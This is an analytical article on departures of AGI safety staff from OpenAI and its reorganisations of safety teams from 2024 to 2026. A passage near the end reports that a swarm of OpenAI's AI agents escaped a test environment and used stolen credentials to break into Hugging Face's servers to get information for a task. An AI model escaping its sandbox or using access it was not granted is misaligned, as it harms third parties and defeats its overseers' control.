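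Senior people without a safety role were leaving too. Peter Deng, the vice president of consumer product, left at about the same time, and Brockman began a sabbatical that he said would last until the end of the year. Only three of OpenAI's 11 founders remained. A list of safety researchers who resigned therefore cannot show whether they were leaving faster than their colleagues without the departure rate for the whole company. Later that month, Kokotajlo told Goldman that, by his estimate, nearly half of the AGI safety staff had left.

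## The August 2024 claim that about 30 AGI safety staff had become about 16

Goldman reported Kokotajlo's estimate in Fortune on 26 August 2024, writing that only about 16 were left of about 30 staff who had been working on issues related to AGI safety. She paraphrased the numbers instead of quoting him, so it is unclear how firmly he stated them. She also reported his view that there had been a slow and steady exodus during 2024, and that nearly half of the staff who once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left the company in the previous several months.

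Kokotajlo knew the group well, but he had resigned in April, four months before the article, and most of the departures Goldman listed came after his. He told her that he still had friends on AGI safety at the company. He would have heard about most resignations from them or from public announcements, but he was less likely to hear about new recruits.

He was also a committed critic of OpenAI. The Decoder reported that he had given up equity equal to at least 85% of his family's net worth to avoid signing the company's non-disparagement agreement. Giving that up suggests he was sincere, but he was not a neutral source.

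Goldman's article doesn't list the 30 people, give a date when there were 30, or define who counted, so a reader can't use it to check the estimate. The references to 2024 and to "several months" suggest a starting point around January, but Kokotajlo may have been thinking of November 2023, when the board fired Altman. "Issues related to AGI safety" could include policy researchers and the people who tested models for catastrophic risks, or almost only alignment researchers.

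### What the two numbers measure

Kokotajlo estimated how many of the people who had been working on AGI safety remained. His estimate implies that about 53% of that group stayed, and it doesn't include new hires. Nobody published the number of recruits in those months, so the size of OpenAI's AGI safety staff that August is unknown.

It is also slightly unclear what the 16 were working on. Goldman's opening sentence is about people who left the company, which suggests that the 16 were those still employed there. Kokotajlo told her that, since Superalignment ended, some of those who remained had moved to other teams where OpenAI let them work on similar projects. Others may have moved to unrelated work, in which case fewer than 16 of the original group were still working on AGI safety.

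A fall from 30 to 16 is a loss of 14 people, or 47%, which fits "nearly half". But both numbers are approximate. Suppose that "about 30" could mean anything from 27 to 33, and "about 16" anything from 15 to 17. The share who left would then be:

| Staff at the start | 15 remain | 16 remain | 17 remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 44% | 41% | 37% |
| 30 | 50% | 47% | 43% |
| 33 | 55% | 52% | 48% |

The group lost between 10 and 18 people, or between 37% and 55% of its members. Within these limits, more than half can have left only if the group began with more than 30 people. The limits are a guess about how people round numbers, and Kokotajlo could have misremembered the numbers by more than that.

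### Fourteen names

Goldman named ten people who had left: Sutskever, Leike, Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov and Kokotajlo himself had left earlier in the year. The total of 14 matches the difference between 30 and 16.

There were enough real departures to account for the estimate, but the match is exact only with particular choices about whom to count. Silicon UK reported that Izmailov had already moved from Superalignment to reasoning research, so he may not have been one of the 30. Schulman had not been a Superalignment researcher. He had helped lead the post-training team, which refined the models behind ChatGPT, before he became head of alignment science, according to CRN's *OpenAI Co-Founder Jumps To AI Rival Anthropic To ‘Gain New Perspectives’*. Someone thinking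 of the AGI safety staff as of January might well have left him out. Without these two, there are 12 departures, or 40% of 30.

Counting two more people would raise the total from 14 to 16, or 53% of 30. Cullen O'Keefe, who also resigned before mid-May, was on the same governance team as Kokotajlo, according to Lawfare. If Kokotajlo counted himself, he had good reason to count O'Keefe. Ryan Lowe, who had worked closely with Leike, had also left by then. The public names therefore support a count of 12 to 16 departures, depending on who is considered AGI safety staff.

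There may have been more. In April 2025, 12 former employees asked a federal judge to let them comment on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Most had worked in safety, alignment or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). Four of the 12 (Kokotajlo, Saunders, Wu and Markov) are among the 14 people named above. The other eight are Steven Adler, Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Gretchen Krueger, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry and Carroll Wainwright.

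Goldman did not say when each of them left, and some probably left outside the period Kokotajlo had in mind. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, did not report Adler's departure until January 2025. Fortune (2024) still described Wainwright as an OpenAI researcher in mid-May 2024, so he left at some point in the 11 months before the court filing. Anyone on this list who worked on AGI safety and had left by late August would raise the number of departures above 14.

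### Who the 30 were

Markov's work helps to show which teams Kokotajlo had in mind. He is listed third among the 13 authors on *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which OpenAI published in January 2024 as part of its Preparedness Framework. The study tested whether GPT-4 would help someone find the information needed to make a biological weapon. The researchers recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students, and gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet and the other half only the internet. With GPT-4, the experts' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students' scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

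This was preparedness work, not superalignment. The first three authors are Tejal Patwardhan, Kevin Liu and Markov, which fits the first names of early Preparedness members known from late 2023. Goldman presented Markov as one of the people who had left the group Kokotajlo described. If Kokotajlo also counted Markov in that group, his 30 included people outside Superalignment. Kokotajlo's own job is also evidence for this, if he counted himself.

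It is hard to fit all of these teams into 30 people, though. Kahn's figure for Superalignment in May was about 25. Adding Kokotajlo and the four known members of Preparedness brings the total to about 30, before counting O'Keefe, anyone else on the governance team or the rest of Preparedness. Kokotajlo may have thought Superalignment was smaller than Kahn did, or he may have counted only the people on each team whose work he thought was about AGI.

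The percentage who left depends heavily on the starting number. Fourteen departures are 47% of a group of 30, 35% of a group of 40 and 28% of a group of 50. Kokotajlo is the only source for the starting figure of 30, and outsiders can't check it because there is no public list of the people who stayed. The figure of 14 departures is much better supported, since they can be checked against names.

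### Errors in retelling

Other writers soon changed the claim. Windows Central's *A former OpenAI researcher claims the ChatGPT maker could be on the precipice* reports in one place that OpenAI had lost almost half of its superalignment team and in another that it had lost more than half. Both versions apply Kokotajlo's estimate to the wrong group. OpenAI had closed the superalignment team in May, and Kokotajlo gave no figure for how many of its former members had left the company.

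According to the same article, Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until early 2023, but he left in April 2024. The error makes him seem a much worse witness than he was, because someone who left in early 2023 would have left before Superalignment or Preparedness existed.

In October, Obsolete's *End of an Era* cited Fortune for the claim that more than half of the employees focused on AGI safety had left, but Fortune had reported nearly half. The figures are rounded, so the loss could have been slightly more than half, but Kokotajlo did not estimate that.

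A less obvious error is to drop the words "AGI safety". Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI’s Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount* implies that the company had a single safety team. The word "quit" is also wrong for Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, whom OpenAI fired. Two later Fortune articles also dropped the words "AGI safety". Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, wrote in September that, according to Kokotajlo, half of the company's AI safety staff had left. A month later Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, wrote that it had "become clear" by August that around half of the safety-focused staff had departed, and did not mention Kokotajlo.

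So within two months, one man's estimate about a group of 30 was being reported as an established fact about everyone who worked on safety. If OpenAI had 100 safety staff on a broad count, losing half would mean 50 departures, far more than the number of people known by name to have left. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* is a better guide, since it gives the figures of 30 and 16, attributes the claim to Kokotajlo and applies it to people working on AGI safety. An accurate short version would be that Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of about 30 AGI safety staff had left OpenAI in the preceding months.

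### OpenAI's statement of 27 August

OpenAI did not reply to Goldman before she published. On 27 August she added a spokesperson's statement that OpenAI was "proud of our track record" of building capable and safe AI and was confident in its scientific approach to risk. The spokesperson agreed that rigorous debate about AI's risks was crucial and said OpenAI would keep engaging with governments, civil society and other communities around the world.

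The statement neither confirmed nor disputed Kokotajlo's estimate, and it did not mention the departures. It was evidently a stock reply, since OpenAI had used almost the same opening words on 4 June in a statement to Android Authority (2024). OpenAI was then responding to an open letter from AI experts, including former employees, who wanted better protection for whistleblowers.

OpenAI did not deny his estimate, but this is only weak evidence that he was roughly right. OpenAI had the staff records, and a much better figure would have been an easy answer to an embarrassing headline. But companies often decline to discuss personnel, and OpenAI could not have corrected him without deciding who counted as AGI safety staff. That would have been hard to reconcile with its safety update of 21 May, in which OpenAI (2024) described safety as covering everything from today's models to far more capable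 future systems, and said the work "has always happened across OpenAI".

### "Individually giving up"

Kokotajlo told Goldman that the departures were not coordinated. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up", he said. He believed OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready for what would follow, and he suspected others had left for similar reasons, though he could not speak for all of them. He thought people who focused mainly on AGI safety and preparedness were being marginalized. He described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

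The turning point for him was November 2023, when three board members focused on AGI safety lost their seats after Altman's return. He was also disappointed, though not surprised, that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. He said the plan in 2022 had been for companies to test for long-term dangers and make voluntary commitments, which would serve as a template for laws.

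Some of the others, including Leike, did say similar things publicly. Saunders had declined to explain his resignation in February, but in August he and Kokotajlo wrote a letter about the California bill. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, they say they resigned because they "lost trust" that OpenAI would develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly.

In a declaration for the 2025 court filing, Markov called Altman a person of low integrity who had lied to employees about his knowledge of the exit agreements. He had come to see the company's Charter as a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff without restraining OpenAI's growth. Markov worked for Anthropic by then, which is some reason for caution, but he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. Obsolete reports that Wu, after leaving in July, said OpenAI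 had reinterpreted its original mission to be fully aligned with profit, though he did not give this as his reason for leaving.

Kokotajlo's explanation, "giving up", fits some of the 14 badly. OpenAI dismissed two of them. Sutskever said he was confident that the company would build safe AGI. Schulman said that a lack of support for alignment research was not why he was leaving (Fortune, 2025). Goldman gives no individual reasons for Kirchner, Burns, Uesato, Bills and Burda. So at most five of the 14, including Kokotajlo himself and Wu, made public statements that clearly point to that explanation.

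Employees also had attractive alternatives to OpenAI. Leike, Schulman and Markov all went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a company that soon raised $1 billion, or $100 million per employee, according to Hetzner. Such prospects could draw away someone who was happy at OpenAI, but a researcher who had lost faith in the company would also need somewhere else to work. Schulman said he wanted to do research alongside people deeply engaged with the subjects that interested him most. Money can't fully explain the departures either, given what Kokotajlo gave up.

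The timing suggests that some of the 14 may have left because they lost the manager they came to work for or the project they cared about, without reaching any wider judgement on OpenAI's readiness for AGI. Four left before May, and the other ten left between mid-May and late August. Eight of those ten left after Sutskever and Leike had resigned and Superalignment had closed.

### Ordinary turnover

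Some of these people would have left in any year. To estimate how many, we would need to know how quickly employees were leaving OpenAI overall, and no trustworthy company-wide figure is available. OpenAI added nearly 1,000 employees in the year to October 2024, but that net figure is compatible with very low or very high turnover.

The speed of the loss can still be worked out. If a group of 30 shrinks to 16 in eight months and continues to lose people at the same rate, the share that leaves in a year is

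1 − (16/30)^(12/8) = 61%

Even the most favourable case in the table, a fall from 27 to 17, comes to about 50% a year. These rates would be lower if Kokotajlo was counting from November 2023.

The closest thing to a comparison is in Obsolete's article, which found that only five of the 29 OpenAI authors on four papers Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 were still at the company in October 2024. If they left at a constant rate over five years, about 30% left each year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about six people in eight months, fewer than half of the 14 implied by Kokotajlo's figures.

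This is a poor baseline for normal turnover, as Obsolete partly acknowledges. Five years is a long time at a start-up, and the count may include some people twice because they worked on more than one paper. The sample is small and consists only of Brundage's co-authors, who may not be representative of the company. It also includes several people who left together to found Anthropic, so it may overstate normal turnover and understate how unusual the 2024 losses were. Judging by this comparison, ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain all 14 departures, but it could explain several of them.

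### How much the loss mattered

Researchers who thought the fear of AGI was exaggerated had little reason to regret these departures. According to Goldman, Ng, Li and LeCun argued that AI could help with what they saw as the real threats to humanity, such as climate change and pandemics. They also thought the intense focus on AGI risk, often by people whose funders had ties to the effective altruism movement, would lead to laws that stifled innovation and punished developers for building models, rather than laws that dealt with how people use them. Such critics gave SB 1047 as an example of a law that would do this harm.

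Their argument is about the value of the work and has no bearing on whether 14 people left. It is also weaker for researchers whose methods helped control existing models or who, like Markov, tested a current model for a specific danger.

Kokotajlo worried about the effect on those who stayed. He told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable opinion inside a company depends on what most people there think and on their incentives, so it was no surprise when AI companies concluded that their winning the race to AGI would be good for humanity. If he is right, each departure makes the next dissenter more isolated, and a headcount of the remaining staff would not show how much harder it had become for them to object.

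## Preparedness and AGI readiness in the second half of 2024

Kokotajlo's figure of 30 people probably included some from outside Superalignment. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI reorganised two of the other teams they could have come from. It gave Preparedness new leaders in July but kept the team, and it closed AGI Readiness in October. One former member of AGI Readiness later testified that about half the team left the company.

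### New leaders for Preparedness

On 23 July, Altman announced that Aleksander Madry was moving to a new research project, which he called very important. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng would take over the preparedness team in the meantime. Kaur and Biswas reported for Reuters that Altman described the change as "part of unifying our safety work". They also cited The Information, which broke the story, as saying that Tejal Patwardhan was expected to manage much of the team's work. She already knew that work, having been first author of the team's January study on biological threats.

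Accounts of Madry's new job differ. OpenAI told Reuters that he would have a bigger role in its research organisation. People familiar with the move said the job was about AI reasoning, according to CNBC's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness’ resigns*, while the company said he would still do core safety work. Obsolete was more critical, writing that OpenAI had removed him from a senior safety post and had in effect made his former duties a lower priority, but it gave no evidence for the second claim. The team's new leaders were two executives, so it had not obviously lost standing. The number of people and chips it had before and after the change would be a better test, but nobody reported those figures.

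Madry stayed at OpenAI, so he does not count as a departure. If OpenAI described his new job accurately, he remained a safety researcher and still belongs in a narrow count, but a team-by-team count would miss him.

Altman did not explain what "unifying" meant. Weng already ran Safety Systems, which handled protections for current products, and now also jointly led the work on catastrophic risks. A practical argument for this is that both groups test the same models before release and can share staff and tools. The change also makes a narrow count harder, because outsiders can no longer separate the two kinds of work by who manages them.

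According to CNBC, OpenAI said in September that the Safety and Security Committee it had set up in May would become an independent oversight committee of the board. This changed who reviewed the safety work but added no researchers. The Preparedness team still existed at the end of 2024. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the Financial Times later disagreed about whether the company had disbanded the team in July 2026.

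### What AGI Readiness did and how it closed

AGI Readiness was an advisory policy team. Rosie Campbell, one of its researchers, studied tests for dangerous abilities, rules for AI agents that act on a user's behalf, and the possibility that AI systems might be sentient. According to her court testimony, reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), the team was particularly concerned about concentrations of power, in which a few companies control a disproportionate share of the world's AI capability. That danger could arise even if an AI did exactly what its owners wanted, so a technical alignment team would not necessarily work on it.

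Miles Brundage, who had joined OpenAI as a research scientist more than six years earlier, announced on 23 October that he was leaving. In his farewell message, he also told colleagues that the AGI Readiness team was disbanding. Its economists would join Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and Josh Achiam's new mission alignment team would take over some of its projects. The remaining members would move to other teams, though Meyer noted that Brundage did not specify which.

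Neither Brundage's message nor the news reports gave the team's size or an official reason for closing it. OpenAI may have seen little point in keeping a small advisory team after its leader resigned, or it may already have been dividing up the work. The economists had left the team shortly before the announcement, which gives the second explanation some support.

According to Meyer, Brundage's responsibilities had already been shrinking. He had once worked on safety testing and current national and international governance, but by 2024 he worked only on how to handle a possible superhuman AGI. OpenAI had meanwhile hired senior people with political experience, including Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane, and they had taken over some of his research on near-term policy. Meyer suggested that losing the economists as well might have finally prompted Brundage to leave. This is a guess, since Brundage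 did not say so and did not immediately answer Meyer's questions, but it fits the order of events.

### Brundage's reasons for leaving

Brundage called the post "essentially my dream job", according to Quartz. He said he left mainly because he thought his research would have more impact outside the industry, wanted to be less biased, and had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI.

The first reason was partly the limits on what he could publish. OpenAI reviewed its researchers' work before publication, and Brundage had helped write several versions of the rules. He thought some limits were reasonable for a company, but he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". He also worried that readers would dismiss his warnings about the urgency of AI's dangers as hype, as people often do when such warnings come from an AI company's employee.

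Brundage's views on China show why an outside position might have suited him. In passages that Obsolete reprinted, he argued that a race between democratic and autocratic countries would make companies more likely to cut corners on safety, and he called for cooperation instead. Obsolete counts Altman among the prominent advocates of such a race. There is no evidence that OpenAI prevented Brundage from arguing against a race while he worked there, but it is easier to do so without an employer who publicly disagrees.

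OpenAI offered to support his new work with funding, computing credits and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or make people doubt it.

Brundage said openly that the limits on publishing had become too much for him, but some readers suspected that he was leaving out a grievance. He had written that he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI should do. One commentator quoted by Obsolete concluded that they must not have been listening, since he would surely have more advice to give in future. Obsolete added that a safety researcher who was unhappy with the company might still avoid criticising it, so as not to discourage careful people from working there. This is plausible, and Brundage did urge people who took the mission seriously to work at OpenAI. But his post can't confirm the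 theory, because under it both criticism and praise would count as signs of discontent.

### "Neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready"

In the best-known sentence of his post, Brundage wrote that no leading AI company was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. He added, "I don't think this is a controversial statement among OpenAI's leadership". According to Meyer, Altman had commented on an earlier draft, so the judgement probably did not surprise him.

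Brundage treated being ready for AGI now and being on track to be ready when it arrives as separate questions. A company that expects to build AGI in several years can say it is unprepared today without admitting to any failure. He was less definite on the second question, but he thought the remaining gaps were large enough that he would work on AI policy for the rest of his career.

If the leaders did agree with him, it is odd that the company closed the team that studied the problem. They may have thought that other teams could do the work as well, or that other things mattered more. A spokesperson said publicly that OpenAI supported his decision and was grateful for his contributions. The spokesperson added that independent research would let him have an impact "on a wider scale" and that OpenAI was confident he would keep raising the quality of policymaking in industry and government.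 The statement did not mention the team or whether he was right about readiness.

### Campbell's testimony

Campbell left about a month after Brundage. On 7 May 2026, she testified as a witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, which accused them of abandoning the company's charitable mission to enrich insiders. She told the jury that while she worked at OpenAI, it had shifted its focus from research towards products and eliminated both of its long-term safety teams, Superalignment and her own. Team members could look for other jobs at the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that kind of work.

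Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that she said about half her team left rather than take another job at OpenAI. This is the most useful statement about how the closure affected staff numbers, because it separates people who left the company from people who only changed teams. It is still hard to turn into a headcount, because the size of the team is unknown, the article does not say whether she included the economists, and she was recalling events from about 18 months earlier.

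The reports of Campbell's testimony are also unreliable on dates. The Mendocino Voice reports that she learned at the end of 2024 that both teams would close, but OpenAI had disbanded Superalignment in May and Brundage announced the end of AGI Readiness in October. Either Campbell or the reporter conflated the two closures. The error doesn't affect her main point, since OpenAI did close both teams.

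Her 2024 farewell message is better evidence of her motives, because she wrote it long before the trial. She told colleagues that, with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, she could work towards safe and beneficial AGI more effectively elsewhere. Some of the past year's changes had unsettled her, as had the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture. But she was glad that OpenAI had supported her "neglected, slightly weird" policy research. The message is consistent with her testimony that she left because she could not continue this work, though it is warmer about the company.

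Under cross-examination, OpenAI's counsel asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes massive amounts of computing power, like that the company got through its deals with Microsoft. She acknowledged that commercial AI products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI's central defence was that the mission costs money and the business pays for it. Campbell's answer is convincing for policy research, which needs few chips, but less so for Superalignment. That team's plan depended on running huge numbers of automated researchers, and its members had complained of having too little computing power.

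She also conceded that Musk's own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. She had signed the November 2023 employee letter calling for Altman's return, she said, because she feared OpenAI would fall apart without him and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Brundage was among the first to sign, and more than 700 of the 770 employees eventually did. If others reasoned as Campbell did, the number of signatures is weak evidence of how staff judged Altman's record on safety.

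Campbell worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. OpenAI partly remedied this in August 2024 by appointing Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher, to its board. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Kolter testified five days after Campbell that, in his experience, the company had not put profit ahead of safety. The jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, so neither ruled on how OpenAI had treated its safety teams.

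### Departures and the count at the end of 2024

At least five people who worked on safety or AGI policy left OpenAI between September and December.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Left in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | Head of AGI Readiness | Late October |
| Lilian Weng | Vice president of research and safety | 15 November |
| Steven Adler | Safety research, including tests for dangerous abilities | Mid-November |
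| Richard Ngo | Forecasting and governance | November |
| Rosie Campbell | AGI policy research | Around the end of November |

Weng had helped run Preparedness for less than four months. She wrote that after almost seven years at OpenAI she was ready for something new, and did not criticise the company. Ngo told colleagues that he had come to OpenAI to work with Brundage and saw no other role there that made sense for him. He added that unanswered questions about the previous year had made it harder to trust that his work would benefit the world. Adler did not announce his departure until January 2025, so a list compiled from public statements at the end of December would have omitted him.

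OpenAI also lost three senior executives on one day in September: Mira Murati, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph. None were safety staff, but Murati's departure may have affected those who were. Meyer reports that she often had to settle arguments between cautious researchers and the commercial team, and that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its release. But Kahn's sources say she also took part in the decisions to refuse Superalignment more chips, so it is unclear whether safety researchers lost an ally.

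Figures published after Kokotajlo's estimate cover different groups, so they don't show whether the group of 16 had grown or shrunk. In her farewell post that November, Weng put the Safety Systems team at more than 80 people, including scientists, engineers and policy experts. OpenAI had about 1,700 employees in October, so her team was roughly 5% of the company. Many of its members worked on protections for current products, and it is unclear whether she included Preparedness. Kolter's figure of about 200, from his testimony in May 2026, covers an even broader group.

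The named departures allow a rough update of Kokotajlo's estimate. If all five people in the table were among his 16, then 11 of the original 30 remained at the end of 2024, or 37%. If none were, all 16 could still have been there, or 53%. The true number is probably in between, because Ngo and Campbell worked on questions close to Kokotajlo's own, while Weng mainly ran Safety Systems. It would be lower if others among the 16 left without saying so publicly. Including new recruits, OpenAI's AGI safety staff could still have been considerably larger than 16.

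## Teams closed, merged and disputed in 2025 and 2026

Between early 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI closed the Mission Alignment team, put its other safety teams under a research executive and denied a report that it had disbanded Preparedness. These changes mostly gave people new jobs or managers, and left outsiders with fewer separate teams to count. At least nine people with safety or ethics jobs also left, including three whom OpenAI fired.

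### Preparedness loses its head

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had taken over Preparedness with Lilian Weng in July 2024, gave up the job in about March 2025. OpenAI did not announce the change, and Obsolete learned of it in mid-April from Candela's LinkedIn post. He wrote that he had become an intern three weeks earlier on a team working on healthcare applications of AI. He had gone into management in 2009 and wanted to build things again.

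A spokesperson said that Candela had helped prepare a new version of the Preparedness Framework and would probably stay involved "in some capacity". If he didn't stay involved, he would have dropped out of both the narrow and the broad count without leaving OpenAI. By contrast, when Aleksander Madry moved the year before, OpenAI said he would still do safety work in his new job.

The spokesperson also told Obsolete that OpenAI had recently restructured its safety organisation. Several teams now shared the preparedness work, each focusing on an area such as capabilities, evaluations or safety mitigations. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees that Sandhini Agarwal had led for two months, took over governance. Its leaders were to serve one-year terms.

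Before this, the size of Madry's team would have given a rough idea of how many people worked on catastrophic risk. Afterwards, a researcher who tested whether a model could help someone make a weapon might be on one team, while the colleague who designed the safeguard against it might be on another, alongside people dealing with ordinary abuse. Employees could also find the arrangements confusing. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was never clear what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it.

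Obsolete also tracked the five senior employees whom OpenAI put on its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Eleven months later, only the head of security, Matt Knight, and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still had the same or similar jobs. Weng and John Schulman had left the company, and Madry had moved to a different job within it.

The amount of safety work can also change while staff numbers stay the same. That April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days. The spokesperson replied that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous". Steven Adler, the former safety researcher, broadly welcomed the new framework but criticised OpenAI for quietly dropping a promise to test models given further training in risky fields such as bioengineering.

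### A new head from Anthropic

On 27 December 2025, about nine months after Candela's move, Altman announced that OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness and warned that the job would be stressful. It paid $555,000 a year plus equity, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*. Neither Rogelberg nor Obsolete names anyone who led the work in the meantime. Rogelberg calls Madry the previous head and omits Candela, which makes the vacancy look 17 months long.

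Altman wanted someone to work on cybersecurity, how to release models with biological abilities, and the safety of self-improving systems. According to Rogelberg, he also mentioned harm to users' mental health. Mental health was not among Preparedness's four original risks, but OpenAI had faced several lawsuits that year alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions or contributed to suicides. The head of preparedness would therefore oversee some work that counts as AI safety only under a broad definition.

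Dylan Scandinaro took the post in February 2026. He came from Anthropic, where he had worked on AI safety and where Leike, Schulman and Todor Markov had gone after leaving OpenAI in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that Altman called him by far the best candidate. Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI and said there was little time to do the work.

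### Mission Alignment

OpenAI had created the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, when Altman announced that Josh Achiam would lead it. At the time, Weights & Biases' *More leadership changes at OpenAI* described Achiam's job as keeping OpenAI's internal culture and operations in line with its mission. OpenAI (2026) described it as "defining and evangelizing the mission".

The team lasted about 16 months. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that OpenAI had closed the team in the preceding weeks and transferred its seven employees to other teams. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* gives the number as six to seven. An OpenAI spokesperson said the members had moved to different roles doing similar work, but did not specify the roles. The company attributed the closure to routine reorganisation in a fast-moving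 business.

Mission Alignment did different work from Superalignment, although journalists have often called it Superalignment's successor. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* states as fact that it was the successor, and Gizmodo wrote that it seemed to be. Superalignment did technical research, which OpenAI moved to other research teams four months before it created Mission Alignment. OpenAI called Mission Alignment "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission and the effects of AI.

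AGI Readiness is more plausibly Mission Alignment's predecessor, since some of its projects were to move there. It is debatable whether Mission Alignment's seven members were safety staff. Data Phoenix argued that part of their job was to make sure OpenAI developed AI safely, for instance by checking that its internal operations were consistent with its mission. That work may well make the company more careful, but most of OpenAI's descriptions of the team are about communication. A strict narrow count would probably include only those who had taken over AGI Readiness projects.

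Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist more than eight years after joining the company as an AI safety researcher. He wrote in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* that he would study how the world will change in response to AI and AGI. He was to work with Jason Pruet, an OpenAI physicist. Achiam resigned in July 2026.

### Safety joins research in July 2026

According to Gizmodo, the news that Johannes Heidecke was also leaving came four days after Achiam's resignation. Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 and led Safety Systems since 2024, when he succeeded Weng. Wired reported that the company was merging its safety and research organisations. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whom OpenAI made vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems under her.

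Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the change was meant to make safety work part of developing new models and give it "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. His other reason was that safety work had become harder than ever to coordinate because OpenAI was training models much more often and releasing them faster.

The first of these reasons resembles OpenAI's case for closing Superalignment in 2024. The second is more specific. If a company releases a model soon after training it, safety staff who first see the model late in the project must either rush their tests or delay the launch. They can avoid this by joining earlier.

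According to TNW, critics of this structure argued that a safety team inside a research organisation is less independent and has less power to delay or block a product. Glaese would be responsible both for research progress and for the people who might want to slow it down. The Safety Advisory Group offered another route for objections, but how much protection it gave depended on its members, whom OpenAI's April 2025 framework did not name.

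It is unclear whether Heidecke left because of the merger. TNW's opening paragraph places his departure after the restructuring, but the line above it places his departure first. Gizmodo suggested that OpenAI might be cutting back its safety procedures to release products faster, but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence.

The reports also differ on when people left. Axios' August article *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* at first places the exits of the head of safety and the chief futurist in the same week as those of several business executives, but further down it correctly treats both as earlier. It also adds Agarwal, who had left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been in her job for less than a year. One of Axios' sources called the executive departures a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders, but did not say whether this included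 anyone from safety.

Axios also cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization", but gave no number of people or teams. The report followed OpenAI's disclosure in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to find information they needed for a task, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

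### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to the newspaper, senior staff on existing teams had each taken over part of the work, such as biological risk or cybersecurity. OpenAI described the change as streamlining. The company was preparing to go public, and Altman had told employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

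On 18 August, OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) accepted the denial and apologised for repeating the original report. As Engadget understood it, the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. TNW kept its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and added the denial above it.

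Both sides accept that preparedness work continues, with different people leading it for different kinds of risk. They also agree that Scandinaro gave up the job of head after less than six months and stayed at OpenAI to work on the risks of AI that improves itself. According to TNW, nobody appears to have lost a job. Engadget's original article referred to "staff cuts" but gave no number or names.

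It is still disputed whether these people form a team. OpenAI's statement mentions no head of preparedness between the subject leaders and Jain, who is in charge of all the safety teams. If a team needs its own leader, this one no longer exists, but OpenAI could reply that the same people are still doing the same work under a common manager. OpenAI had also told Obsolete in April 2025 that preparedness work was spread over several teams, which is close to what the Financial Times described 16 months later as the end of the team. The work may therefore have been divided among teams for most of that time, with a single head for only part of it.

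The question matters more for accountability than for headcount. TNW pointed out that regulators, reporters and employees could hold a named team responsible for a warning, whereas no single team now had a complete view. It also argued in favour of the new arrangement, saying that a central team can receive warnings that nobody acts on, and that specialists who work beside the engineers understand the models better.

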